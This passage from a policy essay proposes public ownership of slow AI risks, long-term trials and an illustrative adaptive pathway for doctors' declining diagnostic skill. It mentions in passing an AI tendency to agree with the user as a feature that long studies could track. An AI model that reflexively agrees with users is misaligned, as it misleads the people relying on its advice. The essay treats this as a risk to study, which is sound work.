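Asbestos makers were in a similar position. According to Gee and Greenberg, Turner Brothers' profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965, while workers, their families and the health service bore most of the costs. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims, far too late to affect how it had run its factories. Liability can encourage caution, but only if executives expect it when they make their decisions.

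A shared risk therefore needs an assessor who can see all the developers' products and doesn't profit from any of them. This is usually a public body. After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain set up a Bank of England committee to look for risks across the whole financial system, because checking banks one at a time had missed the risks they shared. The committee can require banks to hold more capital, so it can act on what it finds.

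Each risk should be assessed by the public body that controls the remedy. A health ministry can change how hospitals use AI and how doctors train, so it should assess lost medical skill. An employment ministry would be better placed to assess the effects on young workers. An AI safety institute could advise both, but it can't rewrite a medical curriculum. Developers would still have to test their own products and supply usage figures, because nobody else has that information.

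Governments can lose track of who is responsible for a risk as easily as companies can. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Michael Livermore, who observes that catastrophic risks often cut across agencies and "are not clearly delegated" to any of them. Slow risks have the same problem, and there is also no emergency to force someone to take charge.

### Longer studies and named owners

Li and colleagues propose that developers publish what their safety evidence covers: which behaviour they tested, on which people, with which memory settings and for how long. A chatbot sold as a companion or personal adviser would need evidence about sustained use, while a tool for a single isolated task would need much less. The researchers acknowledge the objection that such research is expensive and could delay useful products, but respond that companies can try reversible safeguards while the evidence builds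 up.

A six-month trial that paid 2,000 people £200 each would cost £400,000 plus staff, a modest sum for an AI company. Delay is the bigger problem, because the company may have replaced the model before the trial ends. A trial would therefore be more useful if it studied features that outlast any one model, such as long-term memory or a tendency to agree with the user.

The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT researchers is an early attempt to study slow-moving harms from AI. Medicine has far more experience with this. Britain has collected doctors' reports of suspected side effects since 1964, and drug companies often continue trials after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients who had taken it for over 18 months. A four-week trial would have missed this risk. But millions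 of people had already taken Vioxx, and an earlier trial had raised concerns, so even a long study helps only if somebody acts promptly on the results.

Each slow risk should also have a named owner whose job includes tracking it and explaining publicly why they have or haven't acted. In 2019, the Bank of England told banks and insurers to make a senior manager responsible for the financial risks of climate change. The owner's salary is very small compared with the harm at stake. But the owner may get the blame without the power to do anything, or other officials may stop paying attention because the risk now belongs to someone else. The owner therefore needs a budget, access to data and the authority to start at least the first response.

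### A pathway for dependence on AI advice

An adaptive pathway is a plan in which people agree on a series of responses in advance and tie each one to a measured signal. They can do this without forecasting how bad the risk will become, but they have to choose signals that leave enough time for each response to work.

London has used this approach for flooding since 2012, under the Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, tracks indicators such as sea level and the condition of the flood defences, and can bring work forward or delay it as these indicators change. After a ten-year review, it moved the deadline for raising defences upriver of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Capability thresholds for AI models work similarly, so governments and companies could use pathways for both sudden and slow risks.

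Suppose a health ministry wants hospitals to cope if their AI systems fail. Twice a year, doctors diagnose a set of recorded cases without AI. At the start they get 90 percent right, and the ministry decides that below 80 percent an outage would be dangerous. It assumes that, at worst, the score will fall by two percentage points a year. The signal for each response is then

signal = minimum safe score + (yearly fall × years the response needs) + margin for error.

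If 100 doctors each diagnose 40 cases, the standard error of the average is about half a point, assuming the results are independent, so a margin of one point is reasonable. A response that takes three years needs a signal of 80 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 87 percent, and one that takes a year needs a signal of 83 percent. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Score without AI | Agreed response | Time to work | Main cost |
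|---|---|---|---|
| Above 87% | Keep testing | None | One day a year per doctor |
| 87% | For one half-day a month, doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI system's; medical schools add practice without AI | Three years | Slightly slower clinics and some teaching time |
| 83% | Doctors do this for every patient and take refresher courses | One year | Noticeably fewer appointments |
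| 80% | Every shift must include enough doctors who have passed the test without AI, or the hospital cancels appointments | Immediate | Extra staff and longer waiting lists |

The cheapest response takes the longest to work, so a ministry that waited until the score reached 80 percent would have only the most expensive one left. Patients still benefit from AI throughout, because the doctor sees the system's answer before treating anyone.

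The ministry should also look at trainees separately, because older doctors who learned without AI could keep the average high for years while the newest ones did much worse. Gee and Greenberg describe a similar mistake, the "pensioners' party fallacy", in which the surviving pensioners at an asbestos company's annual party seemed to prove that the factory was safe.

Doctors may not need these skills if AI becomes reliable enough, and the pathway allows for that. If hospitals had several independent systems and outages became extremely rare, the ministry could lower the minimum score, but it should do so openly and before the score reaches a signal. In a contribution to Needleman and Gee's chapter, Erik Millstone describes how Britain set its 1982 action level for lead in blood at a point that the vast majority of the population already met, so that it had to do nothing more. To keep the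 ministry from avoiding action in the same way, an independent body should have to approve any change to the signals.

A response that has been agreed on may still not be ready when it's needed, as OpenAI found when Astra reached the Critical threshold. The ministry would have to write the refresher courses and recruit the teachers before the score fell to 83 percent, and pay for them even if the score never fell that far. A pathway also can't help with a harm that nobody knows how to measure. A government could count the decisions its officials make with AI, but that wouldn't show whether citizens could still change those decisions.
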